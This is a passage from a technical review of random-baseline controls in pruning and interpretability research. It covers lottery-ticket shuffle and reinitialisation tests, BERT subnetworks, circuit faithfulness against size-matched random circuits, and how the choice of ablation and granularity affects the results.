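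The shuffling result explains why magnitude pruning before training was surprisingly competitive. Standard initialization gives the weights a different spread in each layer, so deleting the smallest weights removes a different share of each layer, even though the individual values are random. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, the method did no better than random pruning.

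Shuffling even helped SynFlow in the sparsest ResNets. SynFlow tends to delete whole neurons, because once a neuron loses some connections, the remaining ones lie on fewer paths and score lower in the next round. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training still matches the full network, SynFlow had removed 31% of the neurons in ResNet-20. Shuffling spread the surviving weights out again and reduced that figure to 1%.

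Frankle and colleagues also tested score inversion, which deletes the weights a method ranks highest and keeps those it ranks lowest. If the ranking is informative, inversion should lower accuracy. It did for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, but GraSP did equally well either way, so the weights it ranks as good for learning are no better than those it ranks as bad. Passing this check is still weak evidence that a method picks the right weights, because inversion also changes the share of weights kept in each layer. SNIP, for example, passes this check but fails the shuffle test.

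Shuffling the mask or drawing new weights did reduce accuracy when Frankle and colleagues pruned trained networks by magnitude and then trained them further. On VGG-16, magnitude pruning after training could remove 93.1% of the weights before accuracy fell below the full network's, compared with 59% for SNIP before training and 20% for random pruning. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP and SynFlow later in training, the pruned networks were more accurate, and shuffling their masks reduced accuracy more. So the scoring rules of SNIP and SynFlow can identify useful individual weights, but only once training has made some weights more useful than others.

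The lottery ticket results of Su and colleagues fit this pattern. A lottery ticket takes its mask from a trained network but discards the trained values. Su and colleagues also tested partially trained tickets, which keep those values or reset them only to an earlier point in training. With 90% of ResNet32 deleted, a version that keeps the final weights and repeats the learning rate schedule scored 94.14, against 92.61 for the ordinary lottery ticket. Choosing the mask with only half of the data lowered the score to 93.01. Shuffling the values of the surviving weights within each layer lowered it to 92.38, which eliminated the advantage over the ordinary ticket.

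Su and colleagues conclude that partially trained tickets pass their checks. But the value shuffle doesn't change the mask, so it shows that the trained values matter and is weaker evidence about the choice of connections. The values and connections are hard to separate in a trained network, because a rearranged mask would keep a random selection of trained weights, most of them small, and would lose the large ones along with the original pattern.

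### Training settings and a stricter definition

A ticket can also seem special because the full network is undertrained. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, repeated an early ResNet-20 experiment at a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 passes through the data, the full network scored 88.0%, the ticket 87.1% and the reinitialised ticket 80.3%. After 160 passes, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%. The ticket still beat the reinitialised ticket by 4.5 points, but it no longer matched the full network. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%, and the ticket was no better than its reinitialised version.

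Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of the learning rate. They measured what fraction of the largest 10% of starting weights were also among the largest 10% after training, which would be about 10% by chance. At small learning rates the overlap was greater. Weights that started large tended to end large, so a mask from the trained network also fitted the starting weights. Larger learning rates erased this relationship, and the original starting weights then had no advantage over new ones.

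"Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets: Does Your Winning Ticket Really Win the Jackpot?" proposes a stricter test. A "jackpot" ticket must match the accuracy of the full network trained with its best settings, which on CIFAR-10 means coming within half a percentage point. It must also beat reinitialised tickets at any learning rate by more than half a point. Finally, it must beat a small dense network that has the same number of layers but fewer units in each, so that both have the same total number of weights. This last control is a different kind of size-matched baseline, which tests whether starting with a big network had any benefit.

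Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot ticket in any of their networks, though one MobileNet was borderline. Many networks on small datasets contained what they call secondary prize tickets, which match the full network only when both train at the same suboptimal learning rate. They found no clear tickets of either type on Tiny-ImageNet or the much larger ImageNet.

In their VGG-16 experiment, the ticket matched the full network with 91.4% of the weights deleted, but the reinitialised version came within half a point of it. When a sparse network matches the original, the reason may just be that the original was far larger than the task required.

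### Searches that beat rearranged masks

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* left open whether any method could choose individual weights well before training. Sreenivasan, Sohn and colleagues (2022) addressed this question in *Rare Gems* with a method called Gem-Miner. It leaves the random starting weights unchanged and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Only weights that score above 0.5 are used, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the network's errors. A penalty and regular removal of the lowest-scoring weights shrink the network to the required size. With the resulting mask, the network classifies images fairly well even before its weights are trained. The remaining weights are then trained in the normal way.

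Gem-Miner loses accuracy when its mask is shuffled, which is the desired result. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 3.72% of the weights left, it reached 83.4% accuracy. Shuffling the mask within layers reduced this to 78.73%, and using new starting weights reduced it to 78.6%. Sreenivasan and colleagues ran the same checks on ProsPr, which chooses weights by looking ahead through the first few training steps. With 5% of the weights left, it scored 82.67% before shuffling and 82.15% after, a drop of about half a point. The two methods have similar accuracy, so we could not tell from their scores alone that only Gem-Miner depends on which weights it keeps.

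Even for Gem-Miner, most of the score comes from size and layer shares. The shuffled mask, a layer-matched random set, scores 68.7 points above guessing, which is 94% of the original mask's 73.4-point margin. Only the other 4.7 points support a claim about particular weights.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue that methods like SNIP fail because they score weights one at a time. Removing one weight changes how much the others matter, and these changes accumulate when nearly all the weights are removed. Their method learns a probability of keeping each weight, optimising all the probabilities together. The best version trains the network briefly, then freezes the weights and searches for a mask that keeps the masked network's outputs as close as possible to those of the unpruned network.

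On CIFAR-10, tickets from this search beat both layer-shuffled and score-inverted masks. A variant that searches before any training also beat reinitialised tickets. The margins were widest in the sparsest networks. Arora and Teuscher also found that several methods spread the surviving weights over layers in similar patterns, so the better accuracy of their own tickets probably comes from the individual weights.

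With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, the new method scored 80.26%, against 70.18% for SynFlow, 67.73% for SNIP and 62.59% for GraSP. Lottery ticket rewinding prunes in repeated rounds but resets the weights to an early point in training instead of the start. It scored 80.90% but needed 3,058 passes through the data, compared with 320 for the new method. Rewinding has a clearer lead when more weights are left. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of the weights, it scored 71.3% and the new method 66.3%.

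These results suggest that the choice of weights matters most when few are left. Frankle and Carbin saw the same pattern in VGG-19. With up to 80% of the weights deleted, new starting weights did no harm, but in much sparser networks they lowered accuracy a lot. A network with plenty of spare capacity can learn the task through almost any reasonable set of connections. The same control may therefore give different results at different sizes, so a claim that particular weights are special needs to be tested at the size it refers to.

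### Good, random and bad subnetworks of BERT

All of these experiments used image classifiers. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) tried the approach on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Researchers adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adding a small output layer and training for a while on examples of the task. The paper used nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another.

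They pruned the fine-tuned model in two ways and stopped each time before performance fell below 90% of the full model's. Magnitude pruning deleted the smallest individual weights. Structured pruning deleted whole attention heads and MLP blocks, starting with those whose removal should change the loss least, according to the gradients. What remained was the "good" subnetwork. They then built two others of the same size:

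- The random subnetwork drew its parts from the whole model.
- The "bad" subnetwork took the parts that pruning had deleted and added a random selection of the survivors to make up the numbers.

They reset all of these to BERT's weights from before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned each one separately.

With magnitude pruning, the good subnetworks did best and the bad ones worst, with the random ones in between, as expected. With structured pruning, the random subnetworks mostly did as well as the good ones. The good subnetworks had an unfair advantage, because Prasanna and colleagues chose them using the same examples as in the final test. A tie despite this advantage is fairly strong evidence that the chosen heads and blocks were not special for learning the task.

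The bad subnetworks from structured pruning also learned well. Their average score over the nine tasks was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for always giving the most common answer. Older language networks that Prasanna and colleagues list for comparison scored 0.66 and 0.68. The bad subnetworks from magnitude pruning averaged 0.51.

To see how much of the 0.67 came from BERT's earlier training, they also randomly pruned a BERT with random weights to the same size as the bad structured subnetwork and trained it on the tasks. It averaged 0.52, so the weights from earlier training added about 0.15, even in the parts that seemed least useful for the task. This result is the basis for the title's claim that all tickets are winning.

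Most of the "bad" subnetworks also contained good parts, because most subnetworks included over half of the model. If the good subnetwork has 60% of the parts, a bad one of the same size has the remaining 40% plus 20% that are also in the good one, so a third of its parts are good. A random subnetwork of that size shares, on average, 60% of its parts with the good one, and Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these shared parts are enough to explain its performance. Much smaller subnetworks would make a clearer comparison.

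The good subnetworks also changed from one run to the next. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different random output layers and measured how well the runs agreed on which heads to keep. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had low importance scores at any given stage, so pruning could remove many of them with about equal success, and small differences decided which ones survived. A single run per task would not have revealed this variation.

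*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports winning tickets for ten tasks, with 40% to 90% of the weights deleted. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the ticket scored 82.6 with 70% deleted, and the full model scored 82.4. A mask chosen for BERT's original task of filling in hidden words also scored 82.6. At the highest level of pruning where each task had a winning ticket, this mask also counted as a winning ticket for five of the ten tasks. In those cases, good performance after retraining is no evidence that a mask is specific to the task.

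One of its 90% results is uninformative for a simpler reason. On WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, the ticket and the full model both scored 54.9, while always giving the most common answer scores 56 in the comparison table of Prasanna and colleagues. Because the full model did no better than this baseline, a ticket could match it without learning the task.

Both BERT studies date from 2020 and use a model that is small by current standards. Arora and Teuscher noted in December 2025 that nearly all lottery ticket research was still about image classification, and that they did not yet know whether their own results would carry over to language. The findings on layer shares may not transfer directly, because a transformer's layers all have the same design and size, whereas the later layers of a typical image network are much larger than the early ones.

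### Learning a task and having carried it

A set of weights can learn a task well even if it did not carry that task in the trained model. Su and colleagues chose a random ticket containing 10% of VGG19's weights without training the full network, and it reached 93.77% accuracy after its own training. If this proved that those weights had carried the ability in the full network, the same would be true of every other random ticket, yet in a layer that keeps 5% of its weights, two random tickets share only about 5% of the weights they keep.

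A retrained network's score mostly reflects the new training. Sreenivasan and colleagues compared two versions of a mask search in ResNet-20, each of which left 0.59% of the weights. The two sparse networks classified 31.6% and 19.7% of images correctly before training, and 63.5% and 63.7% after it.

Conversely, a set that mattered in the trained model may learn no better than a random one when retrained from new starting weights, because drawing new weights erases everything the set has learned. A winning ticket succeeds because its starting values are good ones to learn from, not because they are already close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin found that in Lenet, the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did.

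Retraining can therefore support claims about how efficiently a sparse network learns, and the layer-matched masks from this research are also useful in other work. But researchers who want to find out what a set of components does in a trained model have to keep the model's weights fixed and switch off the other components.

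## Keep-only tests: circuits against random circuits of the same size

Keep-only tests don't change the trained weights, so they measure what a circuit does in the trained model. Published circuits nearly always beat random circuits of the same size in these tests, mainly because a random few percent of a model's connections recovers almost nothing. Experiments are more informative when they give the random circuits an advantage, such as a much larger size.

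### Six circuits and three strict tests

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Earlier researchers had found four of them in trained transformers:

- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The strike lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43.
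- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it should produce "ley".
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The other two circuits are synthetic. The compiler Tracr turned two short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuits are known in advance. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x.

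Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests based on what an ideal circuit would do. The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on every prompt. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism, each should score higher about half the time, and the circuit passes if it scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed. The test is harsh because it ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored just 1% below the model on every prompt would fail.

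The independence test scores the model with the circuit removed. If nothing relevant is left, this score should be unrelated to the full model's score across prompts. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with a statistic that can detect any kind of dependence, then compared the result with values obtained after shuffling the prompts. Of the four trained circuits, only induction passed (p = 0.669), while the others had p-values of 0.01 or lower.

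The third test looks for unnecessary edges. To measure how much deleting an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, deleted one of the new edges and recorded the change. They did this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. An original edge counts as unnecessary if deleting it clearly does not do more damage than 90% of these deletions.

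| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | No | No | Unclear |
| IOI | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the added edges.

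Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests would miss a real violation. For induction they had 40 stretches of text, and the measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for IOI and docstring. The induction circuit may therefore have passed partly because its dataset was smaller.

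### Random circuits with up to 90% of the model

For the more flexible tests, Shi and colleagues compared each trained circuit with 100 path-sampled random circuits. They measured the squared difference between a circuit's score and the full model's score, averaged over the prompts. To pass, a circuit had to be significantly more faithful than 90% of random circuits under the quantile test described earlier. They repeated the comparison with random circuits of many sizes.

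The IOI and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. So cutting a random 10% of GPT-2 small's edges usually hurts performance on these tasks more than cutting every edge outside the task's circuit. The docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

The docstring and induction circuits are small and come from toy models, so a large random circuit is more likely to contain either one in full. The difference in results therefore doesn't mean that the IOI and greater-than circuits are better.

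Random circuits should match an ideal circuit's performance about as often as they contain that circuit. The docstring and induction circuits performed similarly against random circuits, but a random circuit was more likely to contain one than the other. Shi and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

The comparison with random circuits also failed to detect many unnecessary edges. When Shi and colleagues deleted edges from least to most important, they could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness. The greater-than circuit had beaten random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, though it was about twice as large as necessary. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, because some heads in that circuit make the right answer less likely.

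### Removing the circuit instead

Shi and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, removing each circuit and comparing the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from outside the candidate, removing each of the four candidates did significantly more damage. When they drew from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. In a model with only four layers, random paths probably share many edges with the docstring circuit, so removing them breaks some of the same connections.

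The next test used larger random circuits, up to the size of the whole model. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

This odd result depends on the type of ablation. Shi and colleagues used resample ablation for these tasks, so a fully ablated model behaves as it would on the altered prompt. The altered IOI prompts replace Anna and Tom with other names and favor neither of the original two. The fully ablated model's score, the logit for Anna minus the logit for Tom, should therefore be close to zero. Removing only the circuit mixes activity from two different prompts, which can push the score below zero. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the model without its circuit −1, the squared differences from the full model are 16 and 25, so removing the circuit looks worse than removing everything.

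With zero ablation, the effect disappeared, and the damage from removing the circuit looked steadily less exceptional as the random circuits got larger. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal tests alone can't establish a circuit's quality, particularly with resample ablation.

### Later comparisons at equal size

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used the same approach to check a new search method. The method splits each head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then calculates how much of the deviation reaches later parts of the model. Its circuits contain only attention heads. The greater-than circuit has 5.5% of the heads and the docstring circuit has 31.3%. For IOI, they treated each head at each position in the sentence as a separate component and kept 0.4% of these.

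Their abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, meaning that a circuit was more faithful than 80% of random circuits, by an unstated margin. This held against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's components for IOI and greater-than, and up to 80% for docstring.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, the evidence is weak. Even if a circuit beat all ten, a quantile test at the 5% level would not show that it beats 80% of all random circuits, because that requires at least 14 draws.

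They also compared their circuits with ones that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. At equal size, the handmade circuits were more faithful on all three tasks. A circuit can outperform most random circuits ten or more times its size and still be much less faithful than the best known circuit of its own size.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains the largest set of comparisons, with 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of language models for research. The five models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the word-copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and it should produce the target next. The circuits come from five versions of this task, which differ in how common the words are, with three independent samples of each version.

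The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections and permanently removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output. On average, the circuits kept 30.9% of the connections in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest. In every model except the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Each one also beat all 100 uniform random sets with the same number of connections. If the circuits were no better than random sets, we would expect fewer than one of the 75 to do this.

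Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, report the size of the difference as well as the ranking. They studied whether a model predicts a living or a non-living noun. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

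They ranked connections with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the score. For each model, they then took the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. This circuit had 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They report how much more faithful each circuit was than random connections, and subtracting that difference from the circuit's faithfulness gives the random connections' score.

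| Model | Edges in circuit | Circuit's F | Lead over random edges | Random edges' F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.876 | −0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.935 | −0.014 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |

The random edges recovered nothing, so the circuit's lead over them practically equals its faithfulness. The lead couldn't have been much below 0.85, because Punzo and colleagues chose each circuit for reaching that faithfulness.

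Punzo and colleagues added a stricter control for removal. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges left faithfulness between 0.014 and 0.056, depending on the model. They compared this with removing 100 other sets of 20 edges, drawn from the next 180 edges in the ranking instead of from the whole model. Removing the most damaging of these sets still left faithfulness at about 0.75 in every model. After they deleted the whole circuit, a new search recovered almost nothing.

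The top 20 edges are therefore far more important than the edges ranked just below them, but they may not be specific to this task. The connection from the input words to the first MLP block is among the highest-ranked, and breaking it would probably damage many unrelated tasks.

### When random circuits score above zero

Random circuits did better in *Query Circuits*, which looks for the connections behind a model's answer to a single question. On multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU and ARC Challenge benchmarks, random circuits in Llama 3.2 1B scored about 0.1 to 0.2.

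This is partly because of the measure. For single questions, the usual F is unstable, because the full model and the fully ablated model can have almost the same score, and F divides by the difference. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the ablated model −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gave an F of 2.15. *Query Circuits* replaces F with normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF:

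NDF = 1 − |score of full model − score of circuit| / |score of full model − score with everything ablated|

Negative results are set to zero. The marketing circuit is further from the full model than the ablated model is, so its NDF is 0.

Setting negative values to 0 raises the average for random circuits, because those values no longer cancel positive ones. Suppose a random circuit has an F of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three questions. Its average F is 0, but its NDF values are 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.17. The paper's related explanation is that the ablated model still receives the answer options and spreads its preferences among them, so a random circuit comes close to the full model on a few questions by chance.

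At this level, the random baseline is needed to interpret the results. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG did not beat random edges until the circuits had about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the model. Without the baseline, a reader could have taken a smaller circuit's NDF of 0.15 as a sign that the search had found part of the mechanism.

The paper's own search works better. It builds one circuit from the question and nine more from paraphrases of it, then keeps the one with the highest NDF on the original question. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model, the selected circuits averaged about 0.6 on MMLU. Picking the best of ten can raise the score by chance, so the fair comparison is the best of ten random circuits. On the astronomy questions, that control scored close to 0.2 for circuits of up to about 50,000 edges. The search therefore closes about half of the gap between the random control's score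 and 1, since (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

With more edges, the best of ten random circuits even outperformed the ordinary EAP-IG search, which uses gradients but gets only one attempt. It stayed ahead from about 50,000 to 200,000 edges, or 13% to 52% of the model.

### Scoring a whole range of sizes

A researcher who reports a single circuit has to choose its size, and that choice affects how impressive the result looks. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead test each search method at many sizes and take the area under the curve of F against size. This area was 0.25 to 0.32 for random sets.

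A method that finds nothing still scores 0.25 because of how the curve is drawn, as explained earlier, so 0.25 is the effective zero of this scale. A method that scores 0.70 has covered (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 60%, of the distance from 0.25 to a perfect score.

The area depends only weakly on how compact a circuit is. Suppose F rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to some size s, and then stays at 1. The area is then 1 − s/2. A method that needs 1% of the connections scores 0.995, and one that needs 10% scores 0.95, a small difference for a circuit ten times as large. Half of the area comes from sizes between 50% and 100% of the connections, and few people would call subsets that large circuits. To judge small circuits, readers need the values of F at small sizes as well as the area.

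A high area can also come from circuits that overshoot the model, with F above 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the circuit-model distance, which is the area between the curve and the line F = 1. A lower distance is better, and overshooting increases it. If a random set's F stays between 0 and 1, its distance is 1 minus its area, so the random scores correspond to distances of 0.68 to 0.75. NDF applies the same idea to one circuit at a time.

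### Using the same ablation, metric and granularity

These scores depend on how researchers run the test, so random sets have to go through the same procedure as the candidate. Miller and colleagues conclude that a published faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because seemingly small changes in the ablation can alter it considerably.

In MIB, for example, Mueller and colleagues alter a multiple-choice question by changing the labels of the options, such as from letters to numbers. The ablated parts of the model still receive the question and the options, so the circuit only has to match the answer to its label. *Query Circuits* instead replaces the question with a generic request to choose an option, so the circuit also has to carry the link between the question and the right answer. A circuit that does well in the first test may do badly in the second,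 and the task also differs for the random circuits.

The result also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. With resample ablation, the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recovered most of their models' accuracy. With mean ablation, their accuracy was between 14% and 68%. With zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance. If a researcher tested a candidate with resample ablation and random sets with zero ablation, some of the candidate's lead would come from the less damaging ablation method.

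Granularity can make an even larger difference. A circuit made of connections can be tested at edge level, where only the chosen connections carry normal activity. Many researchers instead test at source level, where a component with at least one chosen connection sends normal activity through all of its outgoing connections, including those that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level testing raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

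Under source-level testing, a random set keeps far more connections than its stated size. The largest Pythia model in the study has 80,581 connections, and a component halfway through has about 200 outgoing ones. If a random set contains 2.8% of all connections, the chance that it includes none of those 200 is 0.972^200, or about 0.3%. Nearly every component in the first half of the model therefore stays on. Adding up the chances for every layer shows that the "2.8%" set would keep about 98% of the connections. It would lose mainly connections near the output, where each component has few outgoing connections.

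The circuit and the random circuits also need to be scored on the same metric, because a circuit can score much higher on one metric than on another. On the docstring task, the circuit that Hsu and colleagues found had an average logit difference of 3.235, which is 88% of the full model's 3.661. But it gave the right answer only 57% of the time, on examples that the full model always got right.

### What size alone earns, and why the control is easy to pass

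In tests that keep only the chosen connections, size alone earns very little, even for sets that contain a large part of the model.

| Share of connections kept | Models and task | Score of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74% | Qwen 3 4B, living or non-living nouns | F of 0.00 |
| 7% to 13% | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, same task | F of −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Up to 13% | Llama 3.2 1B, exam questions | NDF of 0.1 to 0.2 |
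| 50% | GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B, MIB tasks | F of about 0 |

Random circuits recover a much smaller share of the model's performance than the share of its connections they keep, because a connection has no effect unless other kept connections link it to the input and the output.

In GPT-2 small we can count the complete routes that a random set contains. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP block. A route from input to output can skip the heads in a layer or pass through one of them, and it can skip the MLP block or pass through it. Each stop adds one connection to the route. If a random set keeps each connection with probability p, the average number of complete routes is

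p × (1 + 12p)^12 × (1 + p)^12

For p = 0.02, this is 0.34, so at least two-thirds of random 2% sets contain no complete route. Such a set gives the same output as the fully ablated model, so its F is exactly 0. Comparing a circuit with these sets shows little more than that the circuit is connected.

Path-sampled circuits solve this problem, but random sets can fail even when they contain many routes. The animacy circuit in GPT-2 small has about 12% of the model's connections. Random sets of that size contain about 15,000 complete routes on average, but they still had an F of −0.014. The full model has nearly 10^17 routes, and the useful ones must carry the right information from the right word. The routes in a random set also pass through components whose other inputs come from the altered prompt, so the activity that gets through may be of little use.

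When random sets recover none of the full model's accuracy, a circuit that recovers 5% can beat them as consistently as one that recovers 99%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested sets chosen by EAP-IG, with as many connections as the ACDC circuits. In the larger models, these sets recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. The paper attributes this to EAP-IG ranking connections one by one, which can leave the chosen ones disconnected.

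Subtracting the random score doesn't help either when that score is zero, because the circuit's share of the possible improvement over random is then just its original F. The control confirms that the score didn't come from size, but adds no information about how good the circuit is.

Another experiment in the same paper gave random connections a better chance of improving accuracy by adding them to a circuit that already partly worked. This circuit contained only the connections that the search had selected in all five versions of the copying task, and it recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the connections selected for only one version raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for the same number of random connections.

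The connections chosen for only one version had an accuracy of 0% on their own. They would have looked useless in an ordinary keep-only test, because they can't do the task without the core. When the core is kept, the random additions don't have to form a complete circuit by themselves, so the 1 to 3 points are a fairer measure of how much extra size alone helps.

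## Neuron sets against random neurons: removal and patching

The chance level for random sets differs between removal tests and keep-only tests. Keeping only random connections recovers almost nothing, but removing a random few percent of neurons from an intact model usually does some damage. The amount of damage depends on how many neurons are removed, which ones are drawn, and what values replace them. Shi and colleagues encountered these problems when they removed circuits, and the same problems arise in studies that remove or replace neurons.

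### How random damage grows with size

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched for units that respond to grammar in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream at the output of a layer, not an MLP neuron. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one with an error. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

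For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They set those units to zero and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they set a random 1% of units to zero. They repeated the experiment with smaller and larger sets.

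| Units removed | Drop, chosen units | Drop, random units | Difference | Random drop as a share of chosen drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 18% |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 22% |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 84% |

Removing 5% of units instead of 1% doubles the accuracy drop for the chosen sets but multiplies the drop for random sets by 7.6. One reason is that the larger chosen sets include units that respond less to the phenomenon. Another is that accuracy has little room to fall below 50%, which brings the two drops closer together as they grow. The 5% sets are the hardest to distinguish from random sets, but without the random baseline they would look the most important because removing them lowers accuracy the most.

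The drop from removing the chosen 1% also varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, which is less than the average drop from removing random units. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Gemma and Mistral therefore raise the overall average of 7.61 considerably, and the DeepSeek result gives little reason to think that its chosen units matter.

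### Zero and mean ablation

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tried mean ablation on the 1% sets. The drop from removing the chosen units was almost the same as before, at 7.88 points, but the drop from removing random units rose from 1.68 to 5.82 points. The gap between them shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06, and random removal did 74% as much damage as targeted removal.

The likely explanation is an unusual form of mean ablation. Mean ablation normally replaces each component's output with that component's own average. According to their description, Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead replaced every removed unit's output with a single average over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models, this average was almost exactly zero, so mean ablation was practically the same as zero ablation. For these models, the drops from removing the chosen units correlated at 0.988 or higher between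 the two methods. The correlation was only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, whose average was often well away from zero.

If random removal also did about the same damage under both methods in those five models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL must account for nearly all of the increase. Their drops from random removal would have to rise by an average of about 14.5 points to raise the seven-model average by 4.14. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that the chosen units matter less than zero ablation suggested. More likely, the replacement value does harm in almost any unit in one or two models.

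The paper presents mean ablation as a replication because the chosen units still did more damage than random ones. But most of the 7.88-point drop can no longer be attributed to the choice of units. The two drops for the chosen units, 7.61 and 7.88 points, are similar, so the problem is visible only when we compare each with its own random baseline. A better test would replace each unit's activation with that unit's own average.

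### A random average that depends on one layer

Targeted removal doesn't always do more damage than random removal. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied language models that combine standard attention with methods that are more efficient on long texts. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has six layers with standard attention and 18 with a more efficient version called linear attention. They removed all the layers of one type by passing each layer's input straight through to the next, which also skips the layer's MLP block. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen layers.

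On five benchmarks, the full model had an average accuracy of 0.476. Removing the linear attention layers reduced this to 0.202, and removing 18 random layers reduced it to 0.199. The corresponding figures for removing the standard attention layers were 0.210 and 0.206. Each random figure is an average of only three draws. These scores are too low to show whether the type of layer matters. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the two targeted removals left accuracies of 25.0% and 21.4%. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, both left 0%.

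Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it can worsen much further. It is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The full model's perplexity was 7.6. Each figure for random neurons here is an average of five draws.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random average |
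|---|---|---|
| 18 with linear attention | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |
| 6 with standard attention | 625 | 41,154 |

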